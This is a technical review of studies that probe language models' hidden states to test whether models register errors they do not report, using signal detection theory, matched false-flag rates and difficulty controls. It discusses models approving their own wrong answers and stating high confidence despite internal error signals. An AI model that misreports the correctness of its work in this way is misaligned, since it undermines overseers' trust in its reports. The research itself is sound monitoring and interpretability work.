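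The probabilities of the answer's own tokens explained only 10% of the variation in the ratings, and the line-break state explained a further 38%. Most of the pattern also appeared on mathematics and exam questions, in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in the reasoning model Magistral Small. These results suggest that a model asked for a rating mostly retrieves an assessment it formed earlier. However, the prompts told the models not to reason before rating. A model writing a free critique can recalculate, so its verdict can rest on work done after the hidden states at the end of the solution were computed.

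Models also judge an answer differently depending on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same candidate answer either in the model's own turn of a chat or in the user's. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, six open-weight models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a seven-step verbal scale.

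The researchers applied this procedure to all four options, including those the model would not have chosen. Confidence in the four should add up to 100%, but it added up to between 198% and 315% in the model's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's. The effect varies a good deal. On GSM8K, it raised the stated percentage by 30 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by less than 2 for Gemma 3 27B.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related blind spot: models fail to correct errors in their own text that they do correct when the same errors come from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives the average blind spot rate across the fourteen open models in that study as 64.5%, and notes that appending the word "Wait" cut it by 89.3%. Part of the comparison is lopsided, because if a researcher collects errors that a model made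 and left uncorrected, the model's success at correcting them in place is zero by construction, as *Self-Correction Bench* acknowledges.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) addresses another objection, that models favor their own answers whether right or wrong. On questions about medical images, models accepted their own answers more readily than other models' answers, and on average this preference was stronger when the answers were wrong. A model is therefore likely to miss a larger share of the errors in its own solutions than in solutions by others, even when the question at the end is the same.

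### Sensitivity and bias

A model that approves 68% of its wrong answers may be unable to tell them from right ones, or it may tell them apart fairly well but still write "correct" unless its internal signal of an error is strong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes/no judgements, distinguishes these two cases.

The theory assumes that every answer produces some amount of internal evidence that it is right. The evidence for right answers follows a bell curve, and the evidence for wrong answers follows another of the same width, centred lower down. The model says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between them. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive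 Models with Large Language Models* (2026) applies this model to memory tests and calls a negative c "liberal", because it produces more yes answers of both kinds. The rates are

P(yes | right) = Φ(d′/2 − c)

P(yes | wrong) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Let z be the inverse of Φ, H the share of right answers that the model endorses and F the share of wrong answers that it endorses. Then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting and adding these equations gives

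d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Gemma endorsed 98% of its right trivia answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Since z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.68) is 0.47, d′ is about 1.59 and the criterion c is about −1.26. Kumaran and colleagues report 1.67 and −1.34, which correspond to rates of 98.5% and 69.3%, so rounding probably explains most of the difference. They correctly describe the criterion as a bias towards yes, but they call it conservative, when the usual term is liberal.

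With a sensitivity of 1.67 and no bias, Gemma would endorse 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If the theory's assumptions hold, most of the 68% therefore comes from Gemma's bias towards "correct", but one pair of rates isn't enough to test those assumptions.

Bias in a model's verdicts can also make a probe look better than it is. Gemma's verdict, treated as a one-bit classifier, has an AUROC of (0.98 + 0.32)/2 = 0.65. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the AUROC of the underlying evidence is Φ(d′/√2), or 0.88 for a d′ of 1.67. A probe with an AUROC of 0.85 would beat the written verdict by 0.20 but separate right from wrong no better than the evidence behind that verdict.

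Changing the prompt can shift a model's criterion (c) and leave its sensitivity (d′) almost unchanged. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written after being told in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of them were. In 24 of 72 comparisons, the models gave nearly every text the same label under both prompts, and c did not move. In all 14 comparisons with no such saturation, c shifted reliably, while d′ shifted reliably in only three and by 0.10 on average.

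A change in c doesn't always mean that a model has become stricter. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 trivia questions and asked Gemma to judge them. Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's plausible ones, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. Across these four conditions c rose from −1.14 to −0.14, although Gemma endorsed at least 97% of right answers in every condition. As wrong answers become easier to reject, their distribution moves further from that of the right answers. The midpoint between the two, from which c is measured, moves as well, so c approaches zero even if the criterion stays in the same place relative to the right answers.

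### Gemma's verdicts on its own trivia answers

In April 2026, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's internal state at the line break, which shapes the confidence it states, also predicts whether it detects its errors. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions in a few words each and rated its confidence with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, it saw the question and its answer and judged whether the answer was correct, replying Y or N. It then saw its verdict and answered the question again. Accuracy, as graded by GPT-4o, rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

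The researchers compared their probes on the line-break state with a combination of external measurements, such as the probability of the answer's tokens and the model's stated confidence.

| What the probe predicts | Cases | Behavioural measures combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
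| Whether the changed answer is right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

*AUROC for Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA, with probes at layer 30 of 62.*

In the second row, the hidden state predicted which wrong answers Gemma would go on to flag far better than its stated confidence did. The exact figure is uncertain because a plot in the same paper gives 0.892 for what looks like the same separation, but both values are well above 0.715. A text baseline using word counts and lengths reached only 0.564 for predicting the verdict.

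The last row supports the claim that the hidden state reflects whether Gemma can fix an error, but an AUROC of 0.614 is weak, and only about a third of the changed answers were right. The probe did better on GPT-4o's wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. Gemma had originally answered most of those questions correctly, so in that case the probe may mainly detect whether Gemma knows the answer.

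To test whether the line-break state affects the verdict, the researchers used activation patching on 1,000 questions. They replaced the numbers that represent the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about which answer Gemma was checking and lowered its d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the next token had no effect, even though a probe could predict the verdict from it. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.

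The line-break state isn't essential, though. When the researchers replaced only that state with an average, d′ hardly changed. The last token of the answer carries much of the same information. Replacing that token's state at layer 27 lowered d′ to 0.82, and replacing both states lowered it to 0.31.

The main results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, which endorsed 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones (d′ = 1.63, c = −0.83). Among wrong answers, the probe predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.646 for behavioural measures. Patching the line break recovered about 70% of the lost d′, but the loss was smaller than in Gemma.

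The researchers also tested Gemma on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. On the "neither" cases its d′ was only 0.53, and its c was 0.15, so it did not lean towards yes. The probe still scored 0.813 at predicting the verdict among wrong answers, and 0.862 at predicting whether a changed answer was right.

None of these tasks involves multi-step reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues chose factual questions because they leave no reasoning trace to revisit. In trivia, the line break follows a complete answer of a few words, whereas a faulty step in a trace may be followed by dozens of others that depend on it. The experiments don't show whether the state after that step would behave the same way.

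### Predicting the verdict and predicting the truth

The main probe in the trivia study predicts Gemma's verdict, so its AUROC of 0.958 among wrong answers measures how well it separates the errors Gemma will accept from those it will flag. When Gemma accepts an error, the hidden state therefore usually leans towards acceptance too, so the internal signal and the written verdict are both wrong. Across all answers, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured Y over N, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. This is good evidence that the verdict is largely settled before anyone asks for it, but not that Gemma registered an error and left it out.

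A probe trained to predict correctness can use the same hidden states as one trained to predict the model's verdict, but with different labels. When Gemma accepts a wrong answer, the verdict label is "accept" and the correctness label is "wrong". If a correctness probe classifies such answers as wrong on questions it was not trained on, the hidden states contain information that conflicts with the verdict. The published numbers can help a reader tell which labels a study used. For example, an AUROC computed only on wrong answers can't measure how well a probe predicts correctness, because every case has the same correctness label.

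Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on correctness. For 65% of wrong traces, the model stated a confidence of at least 4 out of 5 while the probe put the chance of an error above one half. In these traces, the hidden state conflicts with the stated confidence. The 65% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of correct traces that meet both conditions, which would show how often the probe raises a false alarm.

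The direct test on the trivia data would be to take only the answers that Gemma accepted, roughly 5,350 right and 1,200 wrong, and check whether a correctness probe could separate the right from the wrong. Gemma's verdict is the same for all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the probe reliably separated them, it would be picking up information that the verdict doesn't contain.

There are indirect signs that models hold information about errors they accept. Given another chance to answer, Gemma changed 27% of the errors it had just accepted. Qwen 2.5 7B changed 17% of its accepted errors but only 0.7% of its accepted right answers. Gemma's hidden state at the line break predicted which accepted errors it would change (AUROC 0.867, against 0.556 for behavioural measures). So the hidden state holds more doubt about some accepted errors than others. But the label in that test is Gemma's own behaviour,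 and Gemma changed some accepted errors to other wrong answers.

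## Measuring the gap and ruling out simpler explanations

To measure how much a probe adds to the model's own verdict, a researcher has to compare the two at the same level of strictness, then check whether simpler cues in the text or the problem would work as well.

### Matching the false-flag rate

A detector can catch more errors just by flagging more solutions, and models that write critiques tend to flag few. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, 60 to 65% of the three best judges' mistakes were wrong answers they accepted. A probe with a cut-off of 0.5 may be much stricter than such a judge, and would then catch errors the judge misses even if it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

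The comparison is fair when both detectors wrongly flag the same number of correct solutions:

1. Collect correct and flawed solutions to problems that played no part in training the probe, and have the model critique each one.
2. Count the correct solutions that the critique rejects.
3. Rank the correct solutions by probe score and place the cut-off so that the probe rejects the same number.
4. Sort the flawed solutions into those that both detectors catch, only the probe catches, only the critique catches, and neither catches.
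5. Subtract the probe-only catches that chance would produce.

Take a made-up test with 100 correct and 100 flawed solutions. The critique rejects 10 of the correct ones and 50 of the flawed ones. The cut-off therefore goes between the tenth and eleventh highest probe scores among the correct solutions. Suppose the probe then flags 60 flawed solutions, and the results overlap like this:

| Result | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions |
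|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 40 | 2 |
| Only the probe flags it | 20 | 8 |
| Only the critique flags it | 10 | 8 |
| Neither flags it | 30 | 82 |

The 20 errors that only the probe caught are the candidates for errors that the model registered but did not report, but some of these catches are luck. The probe flagged 8 of the 90 correct solutions that the critique approved, or 8.9%. If the probe had no information about the 50 errors that the critique missed, it would flag them at the same rate and catch about 4.4 of them by chance (50 × 8/90). That leaves about 16 catches, or roughly a third of the missed errors. If a study publishes only the totals, a reader can use the overall false-flag rate instead, which here gives 50 × 0.10 = 5.

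Without matching, the count can be much higher. If the scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, the same probe with a looser cut-off that flags 30 correct solutions would flag about 84 flawed ones, including at least 34 that the critique approved. The increase would come entirely from the looser cut-off, since the probe has no more information than before.

Comparing AUROCs also exaggerates the gap, because the verdict has only one cut-off. In this example, the verdict's AUROC is 0.70 and, under the same assumption, the probe's is about 0.86. The evidence behind the verdict would have an AUROC of about 0.82, so the single cut-off accounts for about three quarters of the apparent gap.

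The table shows 20 errors that only the probe caught and 10 that only the critique caught. If the two detectors were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten, so 100 flawed solutions are too few to tell which is better. There is stronger evidence that the probe has information the critique's verdict lacks. Among the solutions that the critique approved, the probe flagged 40% of the flawed ones and 8.9% of the correct ones, and a difference that large would almost never occur by chance.

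Critiques also vary from run to run. If a second critique caught 12 of the same 50 approved errors, the probe's 20 would be much less impressive, because asking again would recover more than half as many. It is better to collect, say, 16 critiques per solution and use the share that report an error as a graded score. The researcher can then vary the cut-off to match the two detectors at several levels of strictness.

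Matching is hardest when the critique rarely rejects correct solutions. Qwen3-8B accepted 96.4% of the correct GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench, so it wrongly rejected only about seven. The probe's cut-off would depend on the seven or so correct solutions with the highest probe scores, so a few odd cases could shift it a lot. Researchers can estimate this instability by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of cut-off, on resampled sets of problems.

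### The gap that Yuan and colleagues report

In May 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported that their probe scored 0.953 on Qwen2.5-3B, against 0.674 for the model's stated confidence. They presented this as evidence of what they call hidden error awareness. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones.

One of their examples is a problem about a farmer whose 52 cows each give 5 litres of milk a day. The model correctly computed 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 to get the weekly total. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe estimated the probability of an error at 0.932.

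The probe had an advantage over stated confidence, P(True) and answer agreement because only the probe learned from labelled examples. Much of that advantage may come from its 100 labelled problems. The label-free method of Burns and colleagues, applied to the same hidden states, reached only 0.718, about the same as P(True). A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same labels that takes stated confidence, P(True), token probabilities and agreement as inputs. Kumaran and colleagues used a combination of that kind in their trivia study.

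The strength of the result also varies between models.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, held-out problems | Within-problem effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 | 0.69 |
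| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | – | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 | −0.30 |

*Results from Yuan and colleagues. A dash means that they report no figure. The last column compares right and wrong traces for the same problem.*

Yuan and colleagues write that the probe exceeds 0.9 for five of the nine models, but those scores come from cross-validation on the 100 training problems. Three of those five models have no held-out result, and the probe does far worse on new problems for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Five of the nine models have a held-out result, and only Qwen2.5-3B's is above 0.9. The other four range from 0.72 to 0.85. The most detailed analyses use Qwen2.5-3B, the model on which the probe worked best.

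The figure is unstable even for Qwen2.5-3B. In the comparison of token positions, which used 89 cases, the probe on the last token of the full trace reached only 0.800. The highest score across all steps was also 0.800, with a 95% interval of 0.696 to 0.883, so sampling noise alone probably doesn't account for the gap from 0.956. Yuan and colleagues don't explain the difference. It affects their claim that the first step captures 98% of full-trace performance, because that percentage is 0.787 divided by 0.800. Dividing 0.787 by 0.956 instead gives 82%.

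Yuan and colleagues report that 65% of wrong traces combine a stated confidence of at least 4 with a probe score above 0.5, but they don't report the same percentage for right traces. The average ratings allow a rough estimate. If the ratings are whole numbers, an average of 4.87 means that at most 6.5% of right traces were rated below 4. Nearly all right traces therefore meet the confidence condition, so the missing percentage is close to the probe's false-flag rate at a cut-off of 0.5.

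The false-positive rate depends on which AUROC is correct. Under the bell-curve assumption, a probe that flags 65% of wrong traces would also flag about 2% of right ones if its AUROC is 0.953, and about 21% if it is 0.80. A 2% rate would make the probe's flags strong evidence of unreported errors, while a 21% rate would make them much weaker evidence.

The probe probably still catches more wrong traces than the model's stated confidence does when both flag the same share of correct ones. If a rating below 4 counts as a flag, the model flagged at most 6.5% of its correct traces and at most 22.5% of its wrong ones. A probe with its cut-off set to flag 6.5% of correct traces would catch about 80% of wrong ones if its AUROC were 0.953 and about 37% if it were 0.80.

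The token limit may also have affected the labels. Yuan and colleagues limited the models to 512 tokens in some runs and 1,024 in others, and they counted a trace as wrong if its answer didn't match the reference. A trace that hit the limit before reaching an answer would presumably count as wrong. Such a trace ends mid-sentence, while a finished trace ends with its answer, so a probe on the last token could tell them apart without detecting any mistake in the mathematics. The paper doesn't report how many traces hit the limit, but Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved 62%, which suggests that something besides mathematical ability affected the labels. The 72B model also has the highest AUROC in the table.

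Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found this problem in his own data. He studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of its GSM8K answers counted as correct. When the limit was 448, 94.2% of the answers his script could read were correct. Many of the earlier answers had been labeled wrong only because the model ran out of tokens.

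### What a text classifier can find

How much a probe adds to the written text depends heavily on how good the text classifier is.

| Study and model | Text classifier | Text AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, first step | Word counts | 0.590 | 0.787 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, whole trace | Eleven features, boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| Subhnil and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, whole trace | Eleven features, boosted trees | 0.773 | 0.809 |
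| Kirin, Ouro-RLTT, first 48 tokens | Word counts | 0.641 | 0.758 |
| Kirin, Ouro-RLTT, first 48 tokens | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.758 |
| Kirin, Ouro-RLTT, first 48 tokens | Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.770 | 0.758 |

Yuan and colleagues take the 0.197 difference in the first row as confirmation that the model conceals what it has detected. But they trained their text classifier only on the words of the first step, whereas the hidden state at the end of that step also reflects the problem statement. A probe could therefore have beaten the classifier by recognizing hard problems, without detecting anything in the step. The sample sizes also don't match. The table with the text result lists 200 cases, but the same 0.787 for the probe appears in the comparison of token positions, which used 89.

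Subhnil and colleagues' eleven-feature classifier is stronger. It uses lists of cue words to sort the sentences of a trace into roles such as derivation, verification and backtracking, and its features include how often each role appears and which roles follow which. None of the features measures whether the mathematics is correct, yet the classifier performed nearly as well as the probe.

Whether the probe achieved the 0.05 lead required in advance depended on the baseline classifier. The probe fell short against boosted trees. A logistic regression on the same features reached only 0.755 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.738 for the 8-billion-parameter one, so the probe would have passed against it, with leads of about 0.06 and 0.07.

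Kirin's experiment supports the same point with the text held constant. He gave the model logic puzzles, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to judge true, false or unknown. The probe used the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. It clearly beat the word-count classifier but did no better than DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the same text. DeBERTa's result is fragile, though, because its AUROC fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each trace by the first final answer in it instead of the last.

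In principle, the text always contains the information in the model's hidden states, because the model computes those states from the tokens. Anyone with the text and a copy of the model could reproduce them exactly. A text classifier therefore tests only whether a particular reader can extract the information, so a claim that an error is hidden needs to specify from whom. In the farmer's problem, any attentive person can see that a week doesn't have 30 days, and the error was missing only from the model's confidence rating.

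The probe does seem to pick up some signal that the simpler readers miss. Adding its score to the eleven text features gave a gain of about 0.04, which is unlikely to be noise because the tests covered well over 100,000 traces for each model. But nobody has shown that the gain comes from detecting mistakes. It could equally come from a better estimate of how hard the problem is.

The model's output probabilities are another simple baseline for probes. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared the two on code-writing models, using problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probability of the completed code predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.703, compared with 0.677 for the probe. For DiffuCoder, which generates text by gradually filling in blanks instead of writing from left to right, the probe reached 0.842, compared with 0.838 for a measure of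 how spread out the token probabilities were. The written verdict also omits these probability signals, but computing them doesn't require a probe.

### Problem difficulty

A probe can predict failure before the model has made any mistake. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. A logistic regression on that state predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, whether the model's code would pass the tests. The model passed about 40% of the tasks on its first attempt.

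Long prompts might describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone reached an AUROC of 0.657. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco fitted each number in the hidden state as a straight-line function of prompt length and gave the probe only the remainder. If a number is 5.0 for a task and the line predicts 4.2 for a prompt of that length, the probe gets 0.8. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842. More flexible classifiers given the prompt length did no better than 0.657, so a curved relationship with length is unlikely to explain the probe's remaining performance.

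But length is only one sign of difficulty, and Di Cicco did not test a baseline that used LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard categories. The hidden state most likely reflects how hard the task is for this model, because the model has not yet written any code in which it could detect an error. The ±0.008 interval around 0.881 also makes the result look more precise than it is, because it comes from 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks and one model.

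*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports similar results on mathematics and code. Probes on the hidden states before generation predicted success with an AUROC above 0.7 in most settings, and they beat baselines built from word counts and question length. A researcher who uses a few features of the question to control for difficulty may therefore fail to account for much of the model's own estimate of difficulty.

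On trivia and other short questions, some controls for question difficulty can remove most of the probe's advantage. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe of the hidden state predicted correctness only 2.4 points better than the strongest baseline built from the prompt. One baseline included the question's category, which separated questions the models got right 62% of the time from questions they got right 20% of the time. On the obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse.

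Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for how difficulty enters a probe's score. AUROC compares pairs made up of one right and one wrong attempt. Some pairs come from the same problem and others from two different problems, so

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems)

where λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem.

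Suppose a model makes four attempts at an easy problem, of which three are right, and four at a hard one, of which one is right. Pairing each right attempt with each wrong one gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, six within a problem (three for each) and ten between problems. A detector that ignores the content of the attempts could give every attempt at the hard problem the same, higher error score. Within a problem, all its scores are tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. Between problems, it ranks nine of the ten pairs correctly. Its pooled AUROC is therefore 6/16 × 0.5 + 10/16 × 0.9 = 0.75.

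With only one attempt per problem, as in Di Cicco's data, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC reflects only comparisons between problems. It can't show whether the probe detects anything about a particular attempt.

Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness, using 192,315 published answers by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. He predicted whether each answer was right from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, of which there was usually only one. Without any information about the answer itself, this reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range that many probe studies report.

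He then rebuilt a probe from a 2025 study by David that predicts success from the first few tokens of a trace. The data came from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had attempted each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 across problems. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, it was 0.496, no better than guessing. The probe remained indistinguishable from guessing up to 512 tokens, the last point he tested.

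These experiments cover only early hidden states, and the decisive mistake may come later in the trace. Bulut also found exceptions in three of the 22 problems, where a probe trained on that problem alone could tell right attempts from wrong ones after four tokens, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those problems, the wrong attempts were four to six times shorter, so the probe may have detected that the model was about to answer without reasoning.

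Yuan and colleagues did compare attempts at the same problem, using full traces. They generated five traces for each of 50 problems and kept the 13 to 24 problems per model that had both right and wrong traces. The last column of the earlier table gives the difference in average probe score between wrong and right traces, in standard deviations. In their text, they report a range of 0.55 to 0.83 and say every difference is statistically significant, but no value in their table is above 0.69, and the value for Qwen2.5-14B is 0.13. For the reasoning model, wrong traces scored slightly lower than right ones (−0.30), but this was well within the noise on 14 problems.

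If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 and a difference of 0.13 to about 0.54. For Qwen2.5-3B, that is far below 0.956. The average wrong trace on these problems scored 0.481, just under the 0.5 cut-off used for the 65% figure. The probe appears to detect something about individual attempts in three of the five models, but most of its headline score probably comes from differences between problems.

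To control for difficulty, Subhnil and colleagues statistically removed the parts of the probe's score that five variables could predict, much as Di Cicco did with prompt length. The variables were trace length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. The AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729 for the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.722 for the larger. This method can overcorrect. If a model writes longer traces because it has noticed a mistake, removing trace length also removes part of the signal being tested.

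Kirin combined several of these controls on a second set of 1,164 logic puzzles. The hidden states improved the AUROC by 0.153 over token probabilities alone. When he added six facts about each question to the baseline, such as the length of the prompt and the number of rules needed for the proof, the improvement shrank to 0.053, with an interval that just included zero. When the baseline also included the hidden state at the end of the prompt, the improvement was 0.049, with an interval just above zero. Both results suggest that the first 48 tokens of reasoning add a little information beyond what is in the question.

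He also paired right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features. Difficulty can't explain that result, because both answers in a pair are to the same puzzle. But a word-count classifier on the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly.

A further check suggested that both detectors were mostly picking up the model rushing to an answer. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. On GSM8K it ranked only 53% of pairs correctly, with an interval that included chance.

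Pairs like these hold difficulty constant, so they would make a good test of unreported errors if researchers also asked the model to critique both solutions. They could then match the false-flag rates of the probe and the critiques, and check whether the probe catches flawed attempts that the critiques approved. Yuan, Subhnil and Kirin each ran part of this test, but none of them compared a probe with written critiques on right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

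## Whether a detected error predicts a wrong final answer

Papers on probes often fail to distinguish whether the text so far contains an error from whether the final answer will be wrong. A model that has written x + 44 in the bandage problem may redo the sum two lines later and finish correctly. A trace can also be likely to fail before it contains any mistake, which is how Di Cicco could predict failing code from the prompt alone. Yuan and colleagues found both patterns in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average probe scores of wrong and right traces differed most at the first step, by 0.41. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was only 0.11 at first and grew to 0.38, as one would expect if mistakes accumulate.

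A probe can detect errors perfectly and still be unable to predict which of them lead to a wrong final answer. Suppose it gives every trace with an error a score of 0.99 and every clean trace 0.01. Its AUROC for detecting errors is 1. But if a third of the flawed traces recover and reach the correct answer, its AUROC for predicting failure among the flawed traces is 0.5, because they all have the same score.

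Probes trained on final answers can also miss failures. When Subhnil and colleagues tested one on wrong traces from an 8-billion-parameter model, it missed 47% of the failures in which another attempt would have succeeded, and 81% of those in which a single step had made the trace unrecoverable.

### Near-perfect detection, no prediction

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested the same probe on error detection and failure prediction. Their program generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, on topics such as percentages, rates, fractions and compound interest. It produced 1,400 traces, of which 500 were clean. In the other 900, it replaced the result of one step with a wrong value and computed the later steps from that value. The five kinds of error were adding 1 to the result, using the wrong operator, giving the right number in the wrong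 unit, multiplying the result by ten, and taking 100 − p per cent instead of p per cent.

The researchers tested five variants of open-weight models, including Qwen3-4B with and without its thinking mode. They trained a linear probe at every layer to tell clean contexts from corrupted ones, using the hidden state either at the prompt's last token or averaged over all its tokens. They then checked whether the same probe's scores predicted failure on the corrupted traces. They counted a failure when the model solved a problem in the clean version but got it wrong in the corrupted one.

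| Model | Detecting the error | Predicting failure | Best token-probability signal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.997 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

*AUROC values from Goel and colleagues. The detection column gives the better of the two ways of choosing tokens.*

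Before seeing the results, they had also preregistered the hypothesis that an error signal lasting many steps would predict failure better than a high peak. For each trace they computed the highest probe score at any step and the share of steps that scored above the cut-off. Neither number separated failures from recoveries in any model, and they report the hypothesis as refuted.

The models' own statements were no more informative. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating, the models answered at the two ends of the scale and were wrong about equally often at both. The four variants without thinking mode never hedged in 258 traces each. But Qwen3-4B wrote only 18 tokens on average after a corrupted context, which leaves little room to express doubt, and the standard prompt did not ask it to check the earlier steps. Its failure to mention the error is therefore much weaker evidence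 of an unreported error than a written critique that approves the faulty step.

### Checking the sum or noticing an odd number

The probe's detection scores are high, but it is unclear what the probe detects. At layer 0, the model has only looked up a fixed list of numbers for each token and has not yet combined any of them. A probe on the last token has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 there and about 0.9 one layer later. Goel and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from computation and not from the identity of the tokens. But the clean and corrupted versions of a problem end with the same token, so the last token couldn't have told them apart at layer 0. The first layer lets the model copy information forward from earlier tokens, so the jump may show only that some trace of the wrong number has reached the end of the prompt.

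A probe on the averaged hidden states already reaches an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0, where the average records little more than which tokens the prompt contains. Most of the detection is therefore possible without any arithmetic. No processing happens before layer 0, so this score cannot be explained by Goel and colleagues' suggestion that the network has already processed the corruption by the time it reaches the later tokens.

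A probe could detect the errors from the numbers alone, because the program draws its prices, rates and counts from fixed lists. If the correct results in a template are always multiples of 20, for example, the probe could learn that 241 is unusual without checking the calculation that produced it.

The researchers ran two relevant controls. In the first, they held out whole problems, and the detection AUROC changed by at most 0.003. This rules out memorization of the problems as an explanation, but the held-out problems come from the same twelve templates and lists of numbers. In the second, they trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC never fell below 0.91, and for off-by-one errors, which look least odd, it was between 0.916 and 0.992.

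The second control is the stronger reply because it shows that the probe didn't just learn what each kind of error looks like. Still, a probe that reacts to any unfamiliar number would also transfer across all five kinds. The researchers also pooled the clean traces across the splits, so the probe seems to have been tested on clean traces it had trained on. It could have learned to give those particular traces low scores, so that any new trace would rank above them. A better test would make every number appear equally often as a right result and as a wrong one, so that the probe could succeed only by relating each result to the numbers it came from.

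### How much the failure result can bear

Without an injected error, the models solved only 23 to 31% of the problems. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 86 problems, which would mean each model solved 20 to 27. Only those problems can show whether an injected error turns a right answer into a wrong one. With 25 cases split evenly between failures and recoveries, the margin of error on an AUROC is about ±0.23, and an uneven split makes it wider. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a probe that predicts failure moderately well.

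Some of the AUROC values may be defaults rather than measurements. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-4B solved 11 clean problems and one corrupted problem. All three token-probability signals published for that variant have a failure AUROC of exactly 0.500. That value would be a natural default if there were no recoveries to compare with the failures, and the probe's 0.50 may have the same explanation.

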